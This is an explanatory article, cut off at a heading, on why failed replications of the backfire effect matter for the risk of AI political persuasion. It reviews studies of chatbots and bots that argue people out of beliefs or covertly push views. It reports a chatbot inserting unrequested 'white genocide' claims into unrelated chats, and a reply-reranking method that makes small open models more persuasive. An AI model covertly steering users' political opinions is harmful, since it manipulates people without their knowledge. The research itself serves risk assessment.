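# What the failed replications of the backfire effect imply for AI persuasion risk

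## What is the backfire effect, and why would it matter for AI persuasion?

The backfire effect is the supposed tendency of people to believe a claim more strongly after they see it corrected. For much of the 2010s, it worried researchers, journalists and fact-checkers because it implied that correcting people about politics could make matters worse. It matters for AI persuasion because chatbots can now argue with very large numbers of people at once, and the risk depends partly on how people respond. A chatbot that argues for its owner's views would mostly hurt the owner's cause if people responded by holding their own views more strongly, but it could help the owner shift public opinion if they gave way even a little.

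Strictly speaking, a correction backfires when the people who see it believe the disputed claim more, on average, than they would have without it. People who dismiss the correction, or accept it and forget it a month later, do not show the effect.

### The Iraq experiment

The backfire effect became famous through a result in *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock Associated Press story about a campaign stop by President George W. Bush. Every version quoted Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which the Central Intelligence Agency had released in 2004. The report concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons at the time of the 2003 invasion and no programme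 under way to make them. The students then rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement with a statement that Iraq had held large stockpiles and run an active weapons programme right up to the invasion, and that Saddam had managed to hide or destroy the weapons just before American troops arrived.

Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among the other students, agreement fell from 22% to 13% with the correction, as one would expect.

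Nyhan and Reifler also fitted an equation in which the effect of the correction could vary with a student's ideology, scored from −3 (very liberal) to +3 (very conservative). On the five-point scale, the estimated effect came out at

0.240 + 0.359 × ideology,

which works out at a fall of about 0.8 points for a very liberal student and a rise of about 1.3 for a very conservative one. Across the whole sample the correction had no detectable effect. So the backfire belonged to a subgroup, and the subgroup contained 33 people spread over two versions of the story. A handful of different answers would have wiped it out.

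A second round in spring 2006, with 197 students, had mixed results. Nyhan and Reifler repeated the weapons experiment with a shorter story and a simpler statement, and this time the correction worked on conservatives. They guessed at several reasons: the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, conservatives cared less about Iraq by then, or the simpler wording was harder to dispute. A new correction, of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, did backfire. Conservatives' agreement with the claim rose from 36% to 67% (among 60 people), while everyone else's barely changed. A third correction addressed a misconception the researchers expected among liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. It did not change liberals' views, but it did not backfire either.

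Nyhan and Reifler argued that distrust of the press did not explain the backfire among conservatives. A reader who distrusts a correction should ignore it, which would leave their belief unchanged. The researchers also randomly attributed the 2006 stories to either the *New York Times* or FoxNews.com, and the source made no detectable difference.

### Motivated reasoning

The explanation they favoured comes from research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to handle information in ways that protect a conclusion one already likes. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment. It gave 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it the same two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not. Each group thought the study that supported its own view was the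 better research. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, on a scale from −8 to 8, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Two weaknesses of the design are that the students judged their own change of mind and that there was no comparison group that read something else.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge worked out the mechanism in more detail, using arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Their participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger, accepted them without much scrutiny, and argued back against opposing ones. When participants could choose what to read, they looked for arguments that supported their views. Arguing back could turn resistance into backfire. To rebut an unwelcome point, a person has to recall or invent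 reasons for their own view, and someone who does this vigorously enough may end up with more such reasons in mind than they started with.

Following earlier psychologists, Nyhan and Reifler still expected that enough evidence, or clear enough evidence, would eventually change people's minds. This matters more for a chatbot, which can keep supplying evidence, than it did for one paragraph in a news story.

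The Stanford and Iraq experiments also measured different things. A belief is what someone takes to be true, such as that Iraq had weapons stockpiles. An attitude is how far they favour or oppose something, such as the war. A voter may believe that tax cuts lower revenue and still want them. The counterpart of backfire for attitudes is attitude polarization, in which a person holds a position more strongly after hearing arguments against it. It was already in some doubt by the 1990s. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that moderates seldom became extreme after reading mixed evidence, and pointed out that some of what researchers had counted as polarization was people with no view forming one.

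The effect described so far is what psychologists call the worldview backfire effect, in which the correction threatens something the person cares about. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, distinguish it from the familiarity backfire effect, which requires no motive. Telling people that apricot seeds do not cure cancer makes the link between the two more familiar, and people tend to take familiar statements as true. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* adds an overkill version, in which too many counterarguments would cause the backfire. The worldview version matters most for AI because it is supposed to arise on contested issues and among committed people, where political persuaders most want to succeed.

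As late as 2017, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook et al.) called it perhaps the most pervasive kind of backfire. Larger studies have since mostly failed to find it, and Nyhan himself argued in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that other people read far too much into his result.

### Direct argument and indirect channels

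Discussions of AI and opinion use "persuasion" and "manipulation" loosely. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could in principle resist, which excludes threats and force. This includes both rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. In practice the two mix, as in the paper's example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body.

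The backfire effect bears on a different distinction, between direct argument and indirect channels. In direct argument, the AI gives a person reasons for a position. In an indirect channel, it changes what the person sees, writes, trusts or thinks other people believe, without arguing for the position. Examples include a feed that ranks some news stories above others, a writing assistant whose suggestions lean one way, and a crowd of fake accounts that makes a fringe opinion look common. Either route can be honest or manipulative.

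In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) open *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with this episode, then test a subtler version, a chatbot instructed to slip in arguments about universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. They call this stealth persuasion, as opposed to overt persuasion in a conversation devoted to the issue. Stealth persuasion is still direct argument, because users read a case for or against the policy and can argue back, if only privately, even if they don't notice the chatbot's purpose. If counterarguments backfired, stealth persuasion should backfire too, at least when users notice that the chatbot is disagreeing with them.

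Either route can be part of a threat model, which states who could cause harm, how, to whom and under what conditions. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) call for explicit threat models so that tests track real risks. They distinguish misuse, where a person deliberately uses the AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the system causes harm that its user did not intend. A threat model has to be more specific than "AI could manipulate the public". One that could be tested is "A company alters its chatbot's instructions so that it argues for a policy the company favours, to any user who mentions jobs or money."

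### The inference from backfire to safety

If counterarguments make people hold their existing beliefs more firmly, an AI that argues with its users will strengthen the beliefs it is trying to change. Whoever controls the AI would do better to influence users indirectly, for example by changing how their news is ranked, and a risk assessment could concentrate on such indirect channels. If counterarguments don't have this effect, people lack that protection against direct argument, and the assessment must also cover it.

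Even on the evidence of 2010, the backfire effect would have given people little protection against AI persuasion. It would have protected committed people on issues close to their politics, but not the undecided, whom campaigns often target. The backfire was supposed to happen because people argued against a news paragraph in their heads as they read it. A chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up, which might well interrupt that process. And if the effect were reliable enough to protect people, an operator could also exploit it by having a chatbot argue irritatingly for the side the operator wanted to lose.

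Without a backfire effect, an AI's argument should, on average, either leave committed opponents where they are or move them toward its position, rather than push them further away. That alone doesn't make AI persuasion dangerous, because the change could be trivial, or large but short-lived. Nyhan makes a similar point about fact-checks, which usually improve people's beliefs yet leave false beliefs standing for years. He attributes this to corrections that fade, seldom reach the people who need them, and compete with a steady flow of contrary messages from politicians and the media. These obstacles aren't specific to fact-checks, so an AI arguing for a falsehood would face much the same ones, unless politicians already supported the falsehood.

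### From an argument to a harm

Direct argument can do damage on a large scale only if it meets three conditions. It must have a sizeable immediate effect on the people who encounter it. Enough of that effect must last until it matters, say until polling day; the share still present at a later measurement is its retention. The argument also needs reach, meaning that a good part of the population encounters it in ordinary life. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) build on an older political science model in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. They observe that nearly all research on AI persuasion has skipped the question of whether people receive the message.

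Finally, the change has to have bad consequences. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count an outcome as harmful only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or behaviour works against the person's own interests. They also regard manipulation as wrong in itself, even when it fails, which is fair but separate from whether AI can shift public opinion. For a society, the test has to be wider than individual self-interest, since a few changed votes may harm no single voter and still change who governs.

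Researchers report these quantities in units that are easy to confuse. To illustrate, suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot instructed to argue for a bus subsidy whenever transport comes up, and another 1,000 use the same chatbot without that instruction. Transport comes up for 250 people in the first group. At the end, 450 people in the first group support the subsidy, compared with 400 in the second.

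The difference is 45% minus 40%, or 5 percentage points (pp). This is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to the arguing chatbot, including the 750 people who never heard the argument. If all 50 extra supporters come from the 250 who did hear it, the effect among them is 20 pp. The 5 pp figure estimates the effect of deploying such a chatbot, and the 20 pp figure estimates the effect of the argument on people who hear it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single overt conversation moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of stealth argument.

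Suppose the researchers also ask people to rate their support from 0 to 100, and the group averages are 55 and 50. If answers typically lie about 25 points from the average, the 5-point gap is 0.2 standard deviations (SD), a unit that allows comparison between studies with different scales. A shift of 0.2 SD doesn't always change the same number of votes, because it changes more when many people are close to the line between support and opposition.

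If the 5 pp gap shrinks to 2 pp after a month, retention is 40%. If the argument would reach 2% of the public outside the experiment, rather than a quarter of the participants, the lasting change in public support is 20 pp × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.16 pp, or 16 people in every 10,000. This estimate assumes that the people a chatbot reaches in ordinary life are as easy to persuade as the participants. They may not be, because people who bring up politics with a chatbot on their own probably have firmer opinions than those a researcher pays to do it.

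## What did the replications find, and when does backfire still occur?

From 2016 onward, researchers repeated the backfire experiments with much larger samples, and in nearly every one, people's beliefs moved toward the correction on average. Backfire still occurs in a few cases. Some of those results look like noise in the survey questions, but at least one, a response to openly hostile arguments, is probably real.

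### The large replications

Wood and Porter (2016) ran the biggest test, reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, with five experiments covering more than 10,100 people and 52 political issues. They chose polarised issues because backfire ought to happen on those. Participants read mistaken statements by American politicians and said how far they agreed, either straight away or after a correction that used data from a neutral government source (Institute for Public Relations, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*).

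None of the 52 corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), the corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. In an early round of the work, the correction about Iraqi weapons did backfire, as it had in 2005, but the effect disappeared when Wood and Porter reworded the question. Wording may also explain why Nyhan and Reifler no longer found the effect in 2006.

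Kathryn Haglin's 2017 study, *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect*, covers a single topic but is a replication in the stricter sense. Nyhan and Reifler had used a 2012 national survey to correct the myth that the flu vaccine can give people flu. Among respondents who worried a lot about side effects, the correction lowered the stated intention to get vaccinated. Haglin used the same methods and questions and found no backfire, as Swire-Thompson and colleagues report in their 2020 review. Even the original result falls outside the strict definition of backfire, because the correction lowered an intention rather than strengthening belief in the myth. Someone can accept that the vaccine doesn't cause flu and still think harder about its other risks.

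Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, examined attitudes as well as beliefs. They ran the first of their three experiments about ten days after the June 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, when feelings about guns were strong. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs from an invented academic paper that supported gun control, graphs that undermined it, or no graphs. The graphs had almost no effect on an index of specific gun policies. On a direct question about whether gun laws should be stricter, support fell by about 7 pp among people who already favoured stricter laws and had seen the graphs that undermined gun control. Guess and Coppock had not planned this analysis in advance, but the backfire theory predicted that these people would support stricter laws more strongly.

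In the second experiment, 1,169 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, watched two videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos against it named a wage about $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who watched one video from each side. Opponents who watched two videos in favour named a wage about 60 cents higher, though this estimate is less certain.

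The third experiment revisited the 1979 Stanford death penalty study, using materials from a 1990s replication. The 686 participants read different pairs of invented studies, which supported deterrence, contradicted it, or were inconclusive. They then reported their views, whereas participants in the original study had judged how their own views had changed. Neither supporters nor opponents of the death penalty polarised.

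Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimates for supporters and opponents pointed toward the evidence. The exception was a tiny movement on the gun policy index, well inside the margin of error. (The paper's *Errata* corrects a misprinted table and some participant counts, and leaves the conclusions as they were.)

Smaller studies mostly agree. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments in which people read an explanation of the facts and their belief in false political claims stayed below its starting level. The 2020 review also cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, that found corrections generally work.

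### How a noisy question can look like a backfire

Swire-Thompson and colleagues suspected that the early backfire results came from how beliefs were measured. Many studies had measured a belief with a single question. In the studies they reviewed, 37% of single-question measures showed a backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions. Single-question measures accounted for 81% of all recorded backfires.

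A single question has low reliability, meaning that the same people often give different answers when they answer it twice. An answer on a scale from 0 to 10 reflects both the person's belief and chance, such as a misread word, a passing mood, or an arbitrary choice between 3 and 5. Someone who gives a very low answer probably believes the claim less than most people do, but chance probably lowered the answer too. The same chance influences are unlikely to recur, so the next answer will tend to be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

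A little algebra shows how it can imitate a backfire. Let *x* be a person's first answer, *m* the group's average first answer, *r* the reliability (the correlation between first and second answers when nothing happens in between), and *c* the amount by which a correction lowers everyone's belief. If answers spread out equally on both occasions, then

expected second answer = *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*) − *c*.

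Suppose the average answer is 6 and the correction lowers everyone's belief by 2.5 points. If a question has a reliability of 0.4, a person who first answered 1 has an expected second answer of 6 + 0.4 × (1 − 6) − 2.5 = 1.5. The correction seems to have backfired by half a point, even though it worked as well on that person as on everyone else. With a reliability of 0.85, the result is −0.75, which on a real scale means an answer at or near 0, so the apparent backfire disappears. Swire-Thompson and colleagues made the same point with simulated data, using these two reliabilities and a 2.5-point correction.

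Their review includes a 2015 experiment in which the researchers thought an apparent backfire was probably regression to the mean. The experiment measured 315 adults' attitudes to vaccines before and after they read various materials. The people who started out most hostile to vaccines improved the most, while those who started out most favourable seemed to backfire. A real backfire in that second group would be odd, because a correction of vaccine myths should not offend people who already favour vaccines.

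This explanation can't apply to the Iraq experiment, which asked each student for a rating only once. But noise can still distort its results because the samples were small. Random assignment evens out lucky and unlucky answers when each group has thousands of people, but does so poorly with the few dozen conservatives in that study. A difference between such small groups also has to be large to be statistically significant, so the significant differences tend to be exaggerated. And a researcher who checks several subgroups has several chances of finding a significant difference. The subgroups showing backfire have in fact varied from study to study. One study found it among people with the least favourable view of vaccines, another among Republicans reading about climate change, another among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, and another among right-wing participants who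 were paying attention.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) directly tested the measurement explanation in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments, 388 and 532 Americans rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10. The claims ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to the idea that Marmite, the British yeast spread, consists mainly of meat. One group read a correction after each claim and the other did not. Three weeks later everyone rated the claims again. After the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, no claim showed a backfire effect in either experiment.

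Individual ratings still fluctuated a good deal. In the first experiment, for the average claim, about 13% of people who read the correction raised their rating by two points or more, which could be mistaken for backfire if that group were viewed alone. But 24% of people who read no correction raised their rating by that much. In the second experiment, the figures were 14% with a correction and 25% without (the published article reverses these two figures). So the corrections roughly halved the frequency of such increases.

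The jumps were also most common on the claims that people rated least consistently. Across the 21 claims, the correlation between a claim's reliability and its rate of upward jumps after a correction was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Jumps were no more common on claims that people considered important, to themselves or to society, or on claims that they had believed strongly to begin with, although the worldview theory predicts more jumps in both cases.

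Noise can clearly produce many apparent backfires, but it is harder to say whether it produced a particular published one. Answers can be unreliable because the question is bad or because the person has no settled view, and 21 claims are too few to separate reliability from other factors, such as how new the claim was to people.

### Familiar claims and suspicious denials

The familiarity version of the effect, in which a correction makes a false claim feel true by repeating it, has also replicated poorly. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports a small familiarity backfire in one experiment and describes a second experiment designed to replicate it. Overall, according to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people who saw corrections of unfamiliar claims generally did not believe those claims more than people who had never encountered them.

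*Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a replication of a 2017 study in which lists of vaccine myths and facts seemed to backfire. The replication measured each outcome with several questions and took a baseline measurement. FORRT's *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the result as a failure to replicate because no condition increased misconceptions, either immediately or a week later.

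A denial may still backfire when readers have reason to doubt it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes three experiments in which a total of 1,156 people read invented news reports, such as one about a footballer whose club had dropped him from a big match. In some versions, the club chairman denied that a failed drug test was the reason, although nobody had mentioned drugs until then. The denial alone didn't lead readers to blame drugs, even after a week. When the researchers chose stories that would make readers doubt the denial, readers mentioned the denied cause more often in their written answers, but there was no such effect on rating scales. If the result holds up, it would be a problem for a company whose chatbot denies things on its behalf to people who distrust it, but the evidence is weak because the effect appeared on only one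 of two measures.

Some newer work uses the word "backfire" more loosely. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports a test of short videos that teach people to spot manipulation before they encounter it. The researchers describe several small backfire effects, in which viewers sometimes saw manipulation in harmless content, felt less confident about detecting it, or became more willing to share certain manipulative posts. These are real drawbacks of the videos, but none of them involved a correction making someone believe a claim more strongly.

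### Did the issues matter enough?

A defender of the original theory could accept nearly all of this and reply that people take corrections calmly when they have nothing at stake, and that most people have nothing at stake in Marmite or even the minimum wage. A topic can fill the news for weeks without mattering much to the people surveyed. Nyhan and Reifler found some evidence for this view in 2006, when the weapons correction still backfired among conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important problem.

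Yamil Velez trained at Stony Brook University, where Lodge and Taber developed their account of motivated reasoning. In New Instruments' *The Fairest Test*, he recalls imagining their objections as his own results went against their account. They would say that the beliefs weren't worth defending, the information wasn't emotional enough, and the issues were too remote. A language model could write a separate argument for every respondent, which nobody could do by hand.

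Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked each participant to name an issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, turned the answer into a survey question and wrote arguments against the participant's position. (The last three experiments used a later version, GPT-3.5.) The positions seem to have been the kind the theory is about. Participants' average certainty was 96 or 97 out of 100, and about three-quarters of them had held their position for more than four years. The positions covered 66 topics.

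The table lists the results in order of hostility. The comparison group read arguments for their own position in experiments 1 and 2, and an unrelated text in the other three.

| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Strength of attitude | Certainty, or willingness to defend the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,782 | One-sentence counterarguments, alone or mixed with supporting ones | No change | No consistent change |
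| 2 | 1,137 | The same, a week after the first survey | No change | Slightly lower |
| 3 | About 2,000 recruited | A passionate but civil paragraph | Lower (−0.51 on a 7-point scale) | No change |
| 5, civil version | 1,922 in both versions and the comparison group | A civil paragraph | No clear change (+0.09) | Lower (−0.22) |
| 4 | 2,017 | A vitriolic paragraph | Higher (+0.18) | Higher (+0.19) |
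| 5, vitriolic version | As above | A vitriolic paragraph | Higher (+0.20) | No change (−0.02) |

In the first two experiments, Velez and Liu even told half the participants to consider what the arguments meant in light of their existing beliefs and not to worry about whether the arguments were accurate. People did argue back. In the first experiment, about 25% of comments on opposing arguments disparaged them, compared with 9% of comments on supporting ones. But arguing back didn't leave people more convinced of their existing beliefs, as the theory predicts it should.

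The first experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because 71% of participants had already given the maximum certainty score and could not go higher. The third is more informative because it found a clear effect in the opposite direction, with one civil paragraph weakening people's agreement with their own chosen position by half a point (0.26 SD). The drop was larger among people who knew a lot about politics, even though the theory predicts that they should resist best.

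In the fourth experiment, Velez and Liu told the model to be emotionally charged and to attack what the participant had said. A participant who wanted free public college read that the idea was absurd and that "It is time to stop expecting handouts". The researchers also switched to two new measures that gave scores more room to rise, and scores rose on both. They measured how willing participants were to defend their position in settings such as a public interview or a campus speech, and what sacrifices participants would make for it, which they called extremity.

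Because that experiment changed the tone and the measures together, it's unclear which of them brought out the polarization. The fifth experiment tested both tones with the new measures, which partly settled the question. The civil argument made people less willing to defend their position. The vitriolic one raised extremity again, but this time had no effect on willingness to defend the position. The civil argument's estimated effect on extremity was in the same direction and about half as large, though too uncertain to count as a finding. Hostility probably does polarize people on the issues they care most about, but the two experiments that support this agree on only one of the two measures.

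Velez and Liu also doubt that motivated reasoning is the right explanation. People who are insulted may just respond in kind, becoming more combative without rehearsing reasons for their views. If so, their beliefs might be no firmer than before, and the effect could fade once they calm down. The experiments did not include a later measurement that could test whether it does.

Tone matters for AI persuasion because whoever runs the system can choose it. An operator who keeps a chatbot polite need not fear much backlash, even when it argues against positions people have held for years. Fake accounts that insult people are more likely to provoke it, but their operators may be happy to leave everyone angrier.

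### Arguments on Twitter

Survey experiments usually present one argument and measure the response minutes later. Two longer field experiments on Twitter provide the best-known evidence of backfire outside surveys.

Bail and colleagues, in *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018), paid Democrats and Republicans to follow a bot that passed on messages from prominent people on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative, while Democrats showed no reliable change. This is attitude polarization in a fairly natural setting, and the replications above don't account for it. But it differs from an exchange of arguments because the messages came from named partisans, so Republicans may have been reacting to who was speaking as much as to the arguments.

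Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020) tested something closer to covert influence in *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*. They found Twitter users who had posted anti-immigration phrases and followed them with bots made to look like ordinary British men. The subjects were the 1,336 users who followed back and stayed reachable. One bot posted a pro-immigration message every day for three months. A second began by agreeing with the users and gradually changed sides, a technique called pacing and leading. A third posted nothing and served as the control. The two active bots also "liked" the tweets of half their followers. The study measured how often users' own tweets contained the word "illegals".

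Plain arguing did not backfire while the bot was posting. In the second month, the word appeared in 21 of every 10,000 tweets in the control group and 25 in the group that only saw arguments, which was not a significant difference. Among users whose tweets the arguing bot also liked, the rate was 39, a significant difference. The third month followed the same pattern, with rates of 34, 42 and 59. Yang and colleagues suggest that the likes made users notice the bot's messages more. Likes had the opposite effect when they came from the bot that had started out agreeing with people, and its followers had the lowest rate in the second month, at 16.

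After the bots stopped posting, every treated group used the word more than the control group did, including the group that had seen only arguments (26 versus 15). The researchers had no explanation for this.

The control group is the weak point because it contained only 107 users. In the second month their tweets included "illegals" just 42 times, so a few prolific people could have changed the comparison. How often people use the word is also an indirect measure of what they believe. A person may write it more often because immigration is on their mind, and every group's rate rose in the third month, when the American government shut down over funding for a border wall. The bots in both experiments only broadcast messages and never answered objections as a chatbot would.

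### What the failures leave open

All the replications report averages, and an average can move toward the evidence while some people move away from it. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?*, an overview from February 2026, gives a hypothetical example. Of 100 people who think the moon landing was fake, 70 ignore a fact-check, 20 accept it and 10 become more convinced the landing was fake. The group's beliefs become more accurate on average, even though the fact-check backfired for those 10.

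Guess and Coppock explain why experiments struggle to find those ten people. The effect of an argument on one person is the difference between their attitude after hearing it and the attitude they would have had at that moment without it. Nobody can observe both, so experiments can only compare groups. If a group's average attitude moves away from the argument, the argument must have backfired on at least some members, but it may have backfired on some even if the average moves toward it.

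Before-and-after scores don't solve the problem, because about a quarter of people raised their ratings in the 2022 experiments without reading any correction. Researchers can also look at how spread out the answers are, since a group in which some people move toward an argument and others away from it should end up more divided. Guess and Coppock found no such widening in the gun experiment. In the minimum wage experiment, preferred wages were more spread out among some people who saw one video from each side than among people who saw neutral videos. That could be a sign of hidden backlash, or it could equally mean that the videos moved some people further than others, all in the expected direction.

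The average effect matters most when estimating how far an AI campaign would shift public opinion. A minority who backfire, hidden by that average, would matter more if they were unusually active. Ten people who harden their views and start organising could outweigh twenty who quietly change their minds.

Correcting people's beliefs can also leave their attitudes largely unchanged. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan and colleagues tested fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 presidential campaign. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including among his supporters, but did little to change what people thought of him.

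Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment shows the same gap. Reading two studies that found deterrence, rather than two that found the reverse, moved death penalty opponents' belief in deterrence by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, but their attitude to the death penalty itself by only 0.23 of a point. Among supporters, the figures were about 1 point and 0.68. The difference makes sense if supporters rely on deterrence as a reason and opponents mostly object on other grounds, such as the wrongness of killing. An AI that convinces people of a false statistic may likewise not change their vote unless the vote depended on that statistic.

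## How far can an AI move someone by arguing with them?

In experiments, people who talk for about ten minutes with an AI that argues for a position typically move around 10 points toward that position on a 100-point scale. People who start out opposed tend to move further than average. Researchers usually measure these shifts within minutes of the last message, and much of the effect later fades.

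### Conspiracy theories

The best-known early result is about conspiracy theories. Many psychologists expected argument to fail there because they thought people believe such theories because the theories meet a need, such as a wish for certainty or for feeling special. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier debunking had failed because it was too generic. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may not address either person's reasons.

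Researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers gave these answers to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and instructed it to talk each person out of the belief over three rounds of messages. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations took about eight minutes.

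Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the people who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect also appeared for heated political theories, including claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 points). These estimates predate a correction in September 2026, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted revised data with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The average reduction in belief was still about 20%.

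The result doesn't seem to depend on a single detail of the set-up. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the debunking conversation and reported that the effect persisted under most of the changes.

### Policies and candidates

Most conspiracy theories are false, so an AI that argues against them has the better evidence, whereas on policy questions both sides usually have a decent case. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest study of this kind, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for an assigned stance, and conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 percentage points.

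Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation persuaded people more than a written message. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 pp, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 pp more. For GPT-4o, the difference was 2.9 pp. Argyle, Busby and colleagues had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message, but a gap of about 3 pp is easy to miss without a very large sample.

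The study also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Giving models information about the participant, or specially training them to use it, added only 0.4 pp, although such personalization is what many people worry about most. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size and different only in their later training, were 3.5 pp apart.

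The researchers also used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. This added 2.3 pp to the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, went from about 6 pp to 9 pp, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need a leading AI company's cooperation or its best model.

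Opinions of well-known politicians seem harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) is a commentary on experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes.

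Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that roughly one in 25 people in the United States and one in 10 in Canada and Poland changed their voting intentions. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris.

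### AI against expert humans

A shift of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. British participants discussed one of ten policy stances with a partner by text, and the researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a human or an AI. The debaters chose the stances they thought they could argue best. All groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

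The table gives the shift that each group produced, relative to people who had a neutral chat with an AI.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
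| Elite debaters | 56 semifinalists or better at major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 percentage points. Coaching did not close the gap between the human debaters and the AI. The debaters could practise against the AI that had outperformed them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human's estimated effect reached the AI average.

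Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. Some would have crossed the midpoint anyway because answers fluctuate, so the gap between the AI and human groups is more informative than the 48% itself.

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, and it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, give or take 1.7). This suggests that the AI can say much more than a champion debater but isn't much better at choosing what to say. People talk several times faster than they type, so the AI's lead might well be smaller in a spoken debate, which the study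 didn't test.

### Why the number of claims matters

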